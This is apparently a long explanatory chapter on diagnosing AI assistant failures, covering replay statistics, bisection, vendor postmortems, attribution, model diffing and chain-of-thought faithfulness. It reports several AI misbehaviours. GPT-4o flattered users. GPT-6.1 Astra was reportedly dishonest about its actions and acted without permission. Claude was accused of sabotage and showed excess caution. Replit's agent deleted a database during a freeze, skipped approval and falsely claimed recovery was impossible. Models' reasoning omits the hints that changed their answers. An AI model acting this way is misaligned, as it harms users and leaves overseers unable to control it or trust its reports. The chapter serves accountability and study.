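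For rare errors, grading the replies can take more work than generating them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the bank would need about 4,700 replies in each condition. At one minute per reply, grading both sets by hand would take more than 150 hours. A second model could grade them faster, but if it wrongly marked 1% of the correct replies as failures, it would add about as many false failures as there were real ones at the 1% rate, and about twice as many at the 0.5% rate.

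### Comparing the old store with the corrected one

Suppose the bank runs the customer's question 200 times with the retrieval store as it stood on 14 May, and 200 times with only the outdated page replaced. The assistant answers wrongly 12 times with the old store and twice with the corrected one. In most of the other runs with the old store, it finds the two-year rule in another passage or refers her to a loan officer.

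The failure rates are 6% and 1%. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, an analyst can divide it by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The null hypothesis is that the store makes no difference, so the calculation uses the combined rate, $\bar{p} = 14/400 = 0.035$:

$$z = \frac{0.06 - 0.01}{\sqrt{0.035 \times 0.965 \times \left(\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{200}\right)}} \approx 2.7$$

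If the store made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 0.7% of such experiments. Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable when the counts are so small, gives about 1.1%. Either result is good evidence that the outdated page makes wrong answers more common. The size of the effect is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 8.6 percentage points.

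The bank also can't treat the corrected page as a complete fix, because the assistant still gave two wrong answers with the corrected store, and its true error rate there could be as high as about 3.6%.

The replays can't show whether the old page caused the wrong answer in the 14 May conversation. If the measured rates were exact, 1,000 conversations like hers would produce about 60 wrong answers with the old page and 10 without it, so at least 50 of the 60 would be due to the page. The share due to the page is uncertain because it depends on only two failures in the corrected condition, and its 95% interval runs from about a quarter to 96%. To test her own reply, the bank would need the random draws and numerical conditions that produced it, which nobody recorded.

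### Trying until something fails

A journalist or a claimant's expert might keep sending the prompt until the assistant gives a wrong answer, then publish the transcript. The transcript is fair evidence that the assistant can fail, but readers can't estimate how often it fails unless the tester also reports the number of attempts. Even a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs will appear eventually if the tester keeps trying.

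Stopping at the first failure also distorts the estimate. If the true rate is 1% and each tester reports one failure divided by the number of attempts, the average reported rate is about 4.7%, because some testers see a failure early and report very high rates. The bank can make the rate look too low by stopping after a run of correct answers.

Trying many variations creates a similar problem. Suppose an analyst compares the two stores using 20 different wordings of the question, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the store made no difference, at least one comparison would still look significant about 64% of the time. The analyst should choose the main comparison beforehand, or find a promising wording in one set of runs and test it in a new one.

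### Runs that are not independent

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which may not be true of a hosted model. The provider might return a cached reply or keep sending the bank's requests to the same server. If one server in a hundred has a fault and every replay goes to a healthy one, the bank learns nothing about the faulty server from 300 correct answers. On a deterministic system, 300 runs with the same seed produce the same output, so they provide no more evidence than one run.

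An analyst can estimate how much weaker correlated evidence is. If runs come in groups of $m$ and the correlation between two runs in the same group is $\rho$, then $n$ runs are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose that the bank sent its 200 replays in each condition in ten groups of 20, and that the correlation within a group was 0.1. Each set of 200 would then be worth about 69 independent runs. The $z$ value in the comparison would fall from 2.7 to 1.6, which is too low to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard. The bank can reduce this problem by spreading its replays over different days and times, and by using several accounts if the provider allows it.

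### When the failure doesn't come back

Suppose the bank gets 100 correct answers in a row and tells the customer it could not reproduce the problem. Those answers are not evidence that her conversation never happened. The failure may be rare, the provider may have changed the model, or the engineer may have left out a passage from the original prompt. Her request may also have gone to a faulty server that the provider has since repaired.

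The bank's log is much better evidence of what the assistant told her than the replays are. If the log contains the full reply and its hash matches one that an outsider already held on the night of 14 May, 100 correct answers in June are no reason to doubt it. If only the customer has a copy, the replays are slight evidence against her account, but a failure that occurs in 0.8% of runs would still be absent from a set of 100 runs 45% of the time. The bank can tell her only that it ran her question 100 times on a stated version of the model and saw no wrong answer, and that a failure rate of up to about 3% remains possible.

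## Finding which part of the system caused the failure

The bank's replays showed that the outdated policy page makes wrong answers more common, but they didn't test the product manager's edit to the system prompt or anything the provider changed that spring. To find the part responsible, engineers list what changed before the failure and undo the changes one at a time.

### Timelines, ablation and bisection

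The bank can start by comparing the dates of its wrong answers with a timeline of changes. It should use the date of each conversation, not of the complaint, which may come weeks later. Version 7 of the policy page replaced version 6 on 1 April, the product manager edited the prompt on 12 May, and the customer asked her question on 14 May. If the logs contain wrong answers from April to self-employed applicants, the edit can't have started the problem. If every wrong answer came after 12 May, the edit is a strong candidate for the cause, even though the page was already out of date.

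Several things often change in the same week, so the bank should also write down what else each explanation predicts. If the old page caused the errors, they should involve only the rules on that page. If the edit caused them, the assistant should also have become too blunt about other subjects, such as early repayment. A change at the provider would probably affect the bank's other uses of the same model.

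The next step is ablation, which means removing or restoring one part while everything else stays the same. Two parts can act together, so the bank should test all four combinations of page and prompt. The table gives invented counts of wrong answers in 200 runs.

| | Old page | Current page |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt version 41, after the edit | 12 | 2 |
| Prompt version 40, before the edit | 11 | 2 |

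The prompt edit made almost no difference here. But if the old page had produced only two wrong answers with the old prompt, the failure would have required both the old page and the edit. An engineer who had tested only the two pages with version 41 would then have blamed the page alone.

When there are many changes, engineers can use bisection to find the harmful one. Suppose the bank's first release known to fail came 64 releases after the last one known to work. An engineer tests the middle release, keeps the half that must contain the harmful change, and repeats. Six tests are enough, provided the bank can still restore every release.

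Random failures make each of those tests less reliable. Suppose bad releases fail in 6% of runs and good ones in 1%, and the engineer calls a release bad if at least seven of 200 runs fail. A bad release would then pass as good about 4% of the time, and one mistake would send the search into the wrong half of the remaining releases. If all six tested releases were bad, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 22%, so the engineer should retest the final suspect and the release just before it.

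To confirm a repair, the engineer reruns the failing cases with the repair as the only change, then removes it from a test copy to see whether the failure returns.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's September 2025 report on a decline in the quality of Claude's answers shows how hard it is to find the cause of a failure when faults overlap. Users began complaining in early August, and engineers eventually found three separate faults in the serving software.

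| Fault | Started | Anthropic's repair | Models affected | Typical symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | From 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers, often throughout a conversation |
| A wrong setting made unlikely tokens probable | 25 August | By 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies |
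| A compiler bug corrupted the choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | A prompt that failed once and then worked |

Anthropic gives two dates, a day apart, for the change that triggered the compiler bug. The difference matters because engineers had introduced the wrong setting on 25 August.

After a routine change on 29 August to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, the misrouting grew from 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request went to a wrong server, their follow-up messages usually did too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted, while others noticed nothing.

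The misrouting rate also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. This difference would have helped an outsider locate the fault, because when the same model does worse on one platform than on another, the fault is more likely to be in the serving software than in the weights.

Anthropic's first public explanation identified one real cause but did not account for all the complaints. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice that an update to the serving software, since reversed, had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. The dates match the wrong token setting. But that setting went on corrupting Sonnet 4's replies until 2 September, and the misrouting was still getting worse.

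The bug in the compiler, which translates engineers' code into instructions for a particular chip, took the most work to find. In December 2024 engineers noticed that Claude's software on Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. The model computed its probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits for speed, so different parts of the calculation could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround.

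In August 2025 the engineers rewrote the code to remove the disagreement, and took out the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it. The workaround had been hiding another bug, in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. The failures also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on, so trying to observe the bug could make it disappear. The engineers eventually wrote a small test program that failed on the TPU but gave correct results on an ordinary processor, which was strong evidence that the compiler was preparing the code for the TPU incorrectly.

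Bisection would have identified the August rewrite, because the failures began there, but the underlying defect was an older compiler bug. An investigator should report both, since the rewrite led to the failures customers saw in August and the compiler bug still had to be fixed. Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens and worked with the compiler's developers on a fix.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token in the middle of an answer may not change the final score. The misrouting was also so rare at first that accuracy would have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points even if every misrouted answer had been wrong. Anthropic says it also relied too heavily on noisy tests. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change,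 because it seemed routine.

Anthropic never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, despite what it calls extensive investigation, and reversed the change there as a precaution. The other two faults were affecting Sonnet 4 in late August, so complaints about the model could not establish whether the compiler bug had contributed. An end to the complaints wouldn't establish this either, because Anthropic fixed all three faults within about two weeks. The company still lists Sonnet 4 as only possibly affected, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

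### A setting, a bug and a sentence in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces a later decline in quality to the product around the model. The API was unaffected, which narrowed the search to software and settings that only Claude Code and two related products used.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Based on internal tests, Anthropic expected slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and most users kept the new default. Nothing malfunctioned, but Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and now calls it "the wrong tradeoff".

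The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new request, so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. To make it cheaper to resume a session, engineers wanted to delete old reasoning once, after the session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it again at every later turn. As Claude kept working, it had less and less record of why it had started the work, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself.

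The bug also prevented the system from reusing stored work from earlier requests. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. If so, one bug explains two sets of complaints that had seemed unrelated, which makes the diagnosis more convincing.

Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from engineers. One changed how messages queued on Anthropic's servers and ran only inside the company, so staff were using a slightly different system from customers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The bug also appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and they released the fix on 10 April.

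To explain such a difference between two sessions, an investigator needs to know which experiments each was part of. The bank should therefore log every experimental setting with each conversation, even settings that seem to affect only the display.

The third change was a sentence that Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the sentence on 20 April.

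Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran, so the drop could be due to chance, though finding it in two models makes that less likely. The company also says the sentence was harmful in combination with other prompt changes, so a different prompt might not show the same 3% drop.

Users have a harder time confirming that the repair worked. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a Reddit user who said the instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after their announced removal. The user improved the results with a script, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the sentence Anthropic removed, and the script countered five problems at once, so its success can't show which one mattered.

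### Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files

Before Anthropic published its explanation, Stella Laurenzo, who worked outside the company, had tried to date the decline. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies her as the author of a GitHub complaint that Claude Code had become unreliable for complex engineering. Her audit covered 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of recorded reasoning. The GitHub user benvanik (2026) posted an analysis with the same counts, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which Claude wrote from his logs.

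The most useful measure in that analysis is the number of files Claude read per edit. The table lists the weekly figures alongside changes that Anthropic has acknowledged.

| Week starting | Files read per edit | Change that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 launches and decides for itself how long to think |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
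| 2 March | 2.5 | Lower default effort |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Claude Code stops displaying nearly all reasoning |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Caching bug |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

The share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read also rose, from 6.2% in the early period to 33.7% in mid-March. These records were on users' own computers, so they are evidence, independent of Anthropic's account, that Claude's behaviour changed.

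However, the dates don't fit Anthropic's April explanation very well. The ratio had roughly halved by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of Anthropic's three changes. The caching bug began only six days before the data end, and the length limit came two weeks after they end. InfoQ says the symptoms in the audit align closely with the three causes, which may be true of the kind of symptom but not of the timing.

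The launch of Opus 4.6 is a better candidate. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on the forum Hacker News) replied that two changes would have affected the depth of Claude's reasoning. One was the new model's "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to think, and the other was the lower default effort. Another commenter understood Cherny to be acknowledging a separate bug that made adaptive thinking allot too little reasoning. The April report doesn't list adaptive thinking as a cause.

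The audit can't settle this, because the user's work changed at the same time. benvanik said he ran one to three sessions at once in February and five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. Unfamiliar code or less supervision could also have changed how often Claude read before editing. The percentages for the early period imply only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in mid-March. Claude had also deleted most of his January logs, so nobody can check how typical the good period was.

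A script that caught Claude stopping too early or denying responsibility for errors fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. This is weaker evidence of a change than it looks, because benvanik wrote the script in response to those failures, adding phrases as they occurred. A fair comparison would require running the finished list of phrases on transcripts from before 8 March.

The analysis also attributed the decline to Claude Code hiding the model's reasoning. Cherny replied that this changes only what users see and doesn't reduce the amount of thinking. The analysis had estimated the length of hidden reasoning from a signature stored with each block, which had a correlation of 0.971 with the length of visible reasoning in 7,146 blocks. That is good evidence about the length of the stored text, but McCanna points out that the local files contain only summaries of the reasoning. An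 outside auditor therefore can't read the full reasoning.

Users could have tested part of the explanation themselves, because Cherny named settings that turn off adaptive thinking and restore high effort. They could have given Claude Code the same tasks on copies of the same project, changed only one of these settings, and counted files read per edit. If turning off adaptive thinking had returned the ratio to its early level, that would have been much stronger evidence of the cause than any number of old session files.

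### OpenAI's decision to launch a flattering model

A cause in training is harder to isolate. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025, which led the model to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

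People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, along with other changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, but the company had no evidence that they generally did.

Restoring the previous version of the model removed the problem, which is good evidence that the update caused it but doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have to train versions with some of the changes left out. If just four changes might interact, testing every combination would take 16 versions, and OpenAI doesn't report such an experiment. OpenAI also changed the system prompt late on 27 April, the night before it began the rollback, so conversations from those days can't be used to separate the effects of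 the prompt change from those of the rollback.

The account of the decision to launch is more certain. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks did not test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

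The user test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI's user tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had just trained the model to do well on those ratings. More flattery could therefore raise the model's test score even though it made the model worse.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches, even when its measurements looked good. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays reporting that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and went ahead without asking permission. The cancellation is consistent with the promise, but it doesn't show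 how OpenAI weighs testers' doubts when its measurements look good.

### xAI's explanations of Grok's instructions

xAI gave two public explanations of Grok's failures on the social network X in 2025. In May the company said that someone had made the system-prompt edit behind the "white genocide" remarks without authorisation, in the early hours of 14 May, and had bypassed the normal review. It did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, prevent staff from changing them without review, and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

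In July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI said that an update to the software around the model had activated outdated instructions for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people. The company said it had identified the harmful lines through ablations, but it did not publish the test results.

By then outsiders could read the prompts on GitHub and see when xAI edited them. The edit history showed that xAI had recently added a line encouraging politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and had removed it on 8 July as the scandal grew. Many people suspected that line, but xAI blamed other lines. Outsiders could test the published text on a Grok model through the API, but they couldn't recreate the software that assembled Grok's input on X or confirm that the published prompt was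 the one in use.

### How much each company let outsiders check

Two of these companies named both a technical fault and a decision they regretted. The table compares what someone trying to assign responsibility can learn from each explanation.

| Explanation | Technical fault | Decision the company names | Evidence outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 | A tentative account of competing reward signals | Launching despite some testers' doubts | A dated narrative, without test scores |
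| xAI, May and July 2025 | An unauthorised edit, then outdated instructions | None beyond the edit itself | Published prompts and their edit history |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Three serving faults | Removing the workaround, and relying on noisy evaluations | Code excerpts and error rates by platform |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | A caching bug and a harmful prompt sentence | Lowering the default effort | Version numbers, the exact sentence and one test result |

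Anthropic's 2025 report has the best technical evidence, because a compiler specialist can judge whether the published code could fail as described. OpenAI's report is more useful for assigning fault, since it describes what people knew before they launched. None of the explanations names the person who made the decision or includes enough data for an outsider to repeat the investigation.

A company's motive is the hardest part to check. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. Yet it deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort, knowing that results would be slightly worse. Both statements can still be true if "models" excludes product settings, but a customer who gets worse code may not care about the distinction.

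Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that some users suspected Anthropic of rationing computing power. Anthropic told her that demand had strained its infrastructure but that the faults had specific technical causes. The published evidence supports that explanation but doesn't rule out that a shortage influenced the decision about effort. Internal records of that decision would be better evidence on that point than any further test of the model.

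The delay also made users lose some trust in Anthropic. According to Nolan, Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. A software consultant quoted by LeadDev noted that the full report came about seven weeks after the first harmful change. Anthropic spent some of that time investigating, but it knew about the change in default effort from the first day.

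Most service failures get a much shorter explanation. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) attributes about two hours of errors in January to mismatched server settings. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026), from July, says engineers identified and fixed a problem but doesn't say what it was. A customer who lost work in the July incident could establish when the service failed but not what caused it.

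The fullest recent account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, which covers a serious security incident involving OpenAI's own models. The research group METR conducted an outside investigation and released a separate report at the same time. METR's report quoted the models' reasoning, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found almost entirely missing from OpenAI's version.

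Both sides had far less evidence in a November 2026 dispute, in which users accused Claude of deliberately sabotaging machine-learning projects. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who compared a model that Claude had supervised for 24,000 training steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. Swapping the whole agent may show which one did better on that project, but it can't distinguish sabotage from ordinary mistakes.

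As of 28 November, Anthropic had answered only through posts by an employee, Edwin Arbus. He denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work and blamed some of the behaviour on excessive caution. He also acknowledged that for two days after Fable 5's launch in June, Anthropic had applied safeguards to some AI research without making them visible to users. Levytam (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, reports that the company removed these safeguards that month.

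A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), says that Anthropic openly limited some research abilities in version 5.2. Arbus said that these limits make the model less capable but do not secretly damage anyone's work. To argue that the complaints had another cause, he pointed to models without those training changes. This is the right comparison, but a convincing version would give both kinds of model the same tasks and publish the results. Some users relied instead on Claude's own admissions of fault. The software founder Drew Breunig objected that models nearly always apologise when pressed, even if they made the right choice.

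## Tracing the cause into training and testing the model's own explanation

With the current policy page in place, the bank's assistant still gave two wrong answers in 200 runs, whichever version of the system prompt it used. If the traces of those runs show that the model received the full two-year rule and that no tool or filter interfered, the remaining possible cause is the model itself.

The bank can't inspect the internals of a hosted model, so the provider now does most of the work. Its engineers can look for the cause in the training data, in the differences between two versions of the model, or in the calculations that produced a single reply.

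### What an influence score estimates

Training-data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if its developer removed a training example or gave it more or less weight. The direct test is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats this as the gold standard but points out that it would take a new training run for every example.

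Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The analyst chooses a number $\phi$ that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of "Yes" in reply to the customer's question. The influence of a training example $z$ is then

$$\mathcal{I}(z,\phi) = -\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the finished model's weights. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ describes how the model's error on the example would change if each weight moved slightly, and $\nabla\phi$ does the same for the probability of "Yes". The matrix $H$ describes how the total training error curves around the finished weights. A positive score means that slightly more emphasis on the example in training would have changed the weights in a way that makes "Yes" more likely.

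The matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a billion weights would need a billion billion entries. Researchers therefore simplify the matrix, compress the gradients or use copies of the model saved during training. The bidirectional method avoids the matrix by training one copy of the model to make the disputed reply slightly more likely and another to make it slightly less likely. It then ranks the training examples by how much the error on each differs between the two copies.

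To check such estimates, researchers retrain a small model many times. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the usual measure, the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train a model on each of many random subsets of the data and record its output. They then predict each model's output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, so a score of 1 means the predictions rank the retrained models in exactly the right order.

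*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) checked its approximation of training-data influence using 100 copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each retrained on half of the training text. A second check removed the highest-ranked passages, retrained the model and compared the damage with the damage from removing random passages. No provider is likely to retrain a commercial model 100 times for one complaint, so investigators would have to trust the approximation on models far larger than those used to check it.

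*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers actually changed the data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that redundant documents make attribution less accurate. For example, suppose 100 web pages in the training data say that lenders accept one year of accounts. Removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each could get a score near zero even if together they taught the model the wrong rule.

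Outsiders can search a model's training data when the developer publishes it, as the research institute Ai2 does for its OLMo models. Ai2's OLMoTrace finds passages in the training data that match a model's output word for word. A match proves that the text was available during training, but the model might have produced the same words without it. Exact matching also misses paraphrases.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe attribution as a forensic indicator, not automatic proof of cause. But in their hypothetical case of the fraudulent financial product, the provider uses attribution to blame poisoned training examples, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade this finding as high confidence. That grade seems too high unless the provider also retrains the model without those examples and the behaviour disappears. Retraining may be affordable if the examples came from a short final stage of training.

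### Comparing the model before and after a training change

If the wrong answers began when the provider released a new version, its engineers can compare checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from before and after the change, a method called model diffing. They can subtract one set of weights from the other and look for the directions in which each layer changed most. They can also give both models the same text and compare their activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes before producing its output.

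When a model has been narrowly trained on a single subject, comparing it with the original model can easily reveal that subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) identified the subject using only the first few tokens of unrelated text. *Diff Mining* (2026) instead compares the scores the two models give to possible next tokens. It detected hidden training objectives in harder cases where an earlier method had failed, and it could separate two subjects when a model had been trained on both.

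Outsiders may not need the weights to compare two versions of a model. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how two models' behaviour differed. This worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into simpler patterns called features. The bank could try the same approach while the provider still offers both versions.

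Published scores give little help in choosing a method because they measure different things. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that researchers tested a leading weight-based method on whether it flagged individual inputs that triggered a planted behaviour, and a leading activation-based method on whether it led to a correct description of the whole training change. Most such tests also use one deliberate, narrow change, whereas a commercial update may alter many things at once.

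A feature that appears after an update may also reflect the text used in the comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control for this. Researchers adapt a sparse autoencoder to the old model reading the new training data, then to the new model reading the old data, and then to the new model reading the new data. Only features that appear in the last combination and neither of the others are likely to come from the training change.

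The tool itself can create apparent differences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a simulation with known true factors. A gap between groups of features appeared when the tool had 1,024 slots for 700 factors, and disappeared when it had 4,096 slots for 450.

Even a reliable comparison shows only what changed in the model, not which part of an update caused the change. For example, a comparison alone couldn't have shown whether GPT-4o's flattery came from the new reward signal or the rest of the update.

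### Reading activations

The provider no longer has the activations that produced the reply to the customer, but it can recompute them almost exactly if it still has her full prompt, the reply and the same weights.

Activations are harder to interpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. If the second model can rebuild it accurately, the description must have carried much of the information. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The researchers traced this to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies untranslated.

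Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, examined that case and three others from the same work. They argue that a language model could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In a broader test, an AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some edits had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and others by no more than 15. The agent then tried again with one of three tools for reading activations, including the natural-language one.

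None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two main models tested. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers deliberately trained an odd behaviour into a model. In those tests, a suspicious concept could stand out because nothing in the prompt explained it.

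This result counts against using activation readings alone to explain an ordinary mistake. It is weaker evidence about hidden behaviour that no prompt edit can isolate, and it does not cover a stronger test in which engineers alter an activation and see whether the reply changes.

The table shows what each approach requires.

| Method | Access needed | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data attribution | Weights and training data | The original developer, or anyone if both are public |
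| Comparison of weights or activations | Both versions of the weights | The provider, or anyone if both versions are public |
| Comparison of replies | Ability to query both versions | The bank, until the provider retires the older one |
| Activation analysis | Weights and software that records the calculations | The provider, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Editing the scenario | Ability to send prompts | The bank, and often a regulator or customer |

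### The database that could be restored after all

An investigator with no access to the weights may be tempted to ask the model what went wrong. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin did this in July 2025, after a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database he was using. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and the agent deleted it during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent replied that it had run unauthorised commands, ignored an instruction to wait for human approval and panicked when its queries returned nothing.

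Replit's agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, according to a post of his quoted by the AI Incident Database. He tried one anyway, and it worked. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already said that a rollback reverses database changes.

Some of the agent's statements deserve more trust than others. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, which logs could also have shown. The statement about recovery was false, and anyone could have checked it by reading the documentation or attempting a recovery. No log could show that the agent panicked. People often explain their mistakes that way, and a model trained on their writing can produce the same explanation whether or not anything similar happened in its calculations.

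A model generates an explanation of its earlier answer the same way it generates any other reply, and it has no separate record of how it computed that answer. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models nevertheless have information about their own behaviour that outsiders lack. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how prompt edits would affect a model's replies. They trained one version of each model on data about itself and another on data about the other model. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did. Other researchers have reported mixed results on this question, but an investigator has no good reason to prefer the model's account to an informed guess by someone else who has read the transcript.

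### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning seems more useful than an explanation requested afterwards, because the answer can depend on it. To test whether the reasoning is complete, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a planted answer key. They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

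*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's 2025 experiment of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the detail in an explanation was not evidence that it was complete.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was a claim that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, the rate was 35.5%.

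These figures depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same responses gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have switched by chance.

The final answers that users see are even less complete. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A bank that saves only final answers would lose most of these clues.

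Newer models still leave influences out of their reasoning, especially when those influences come from a document. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. For answers that followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to do so.

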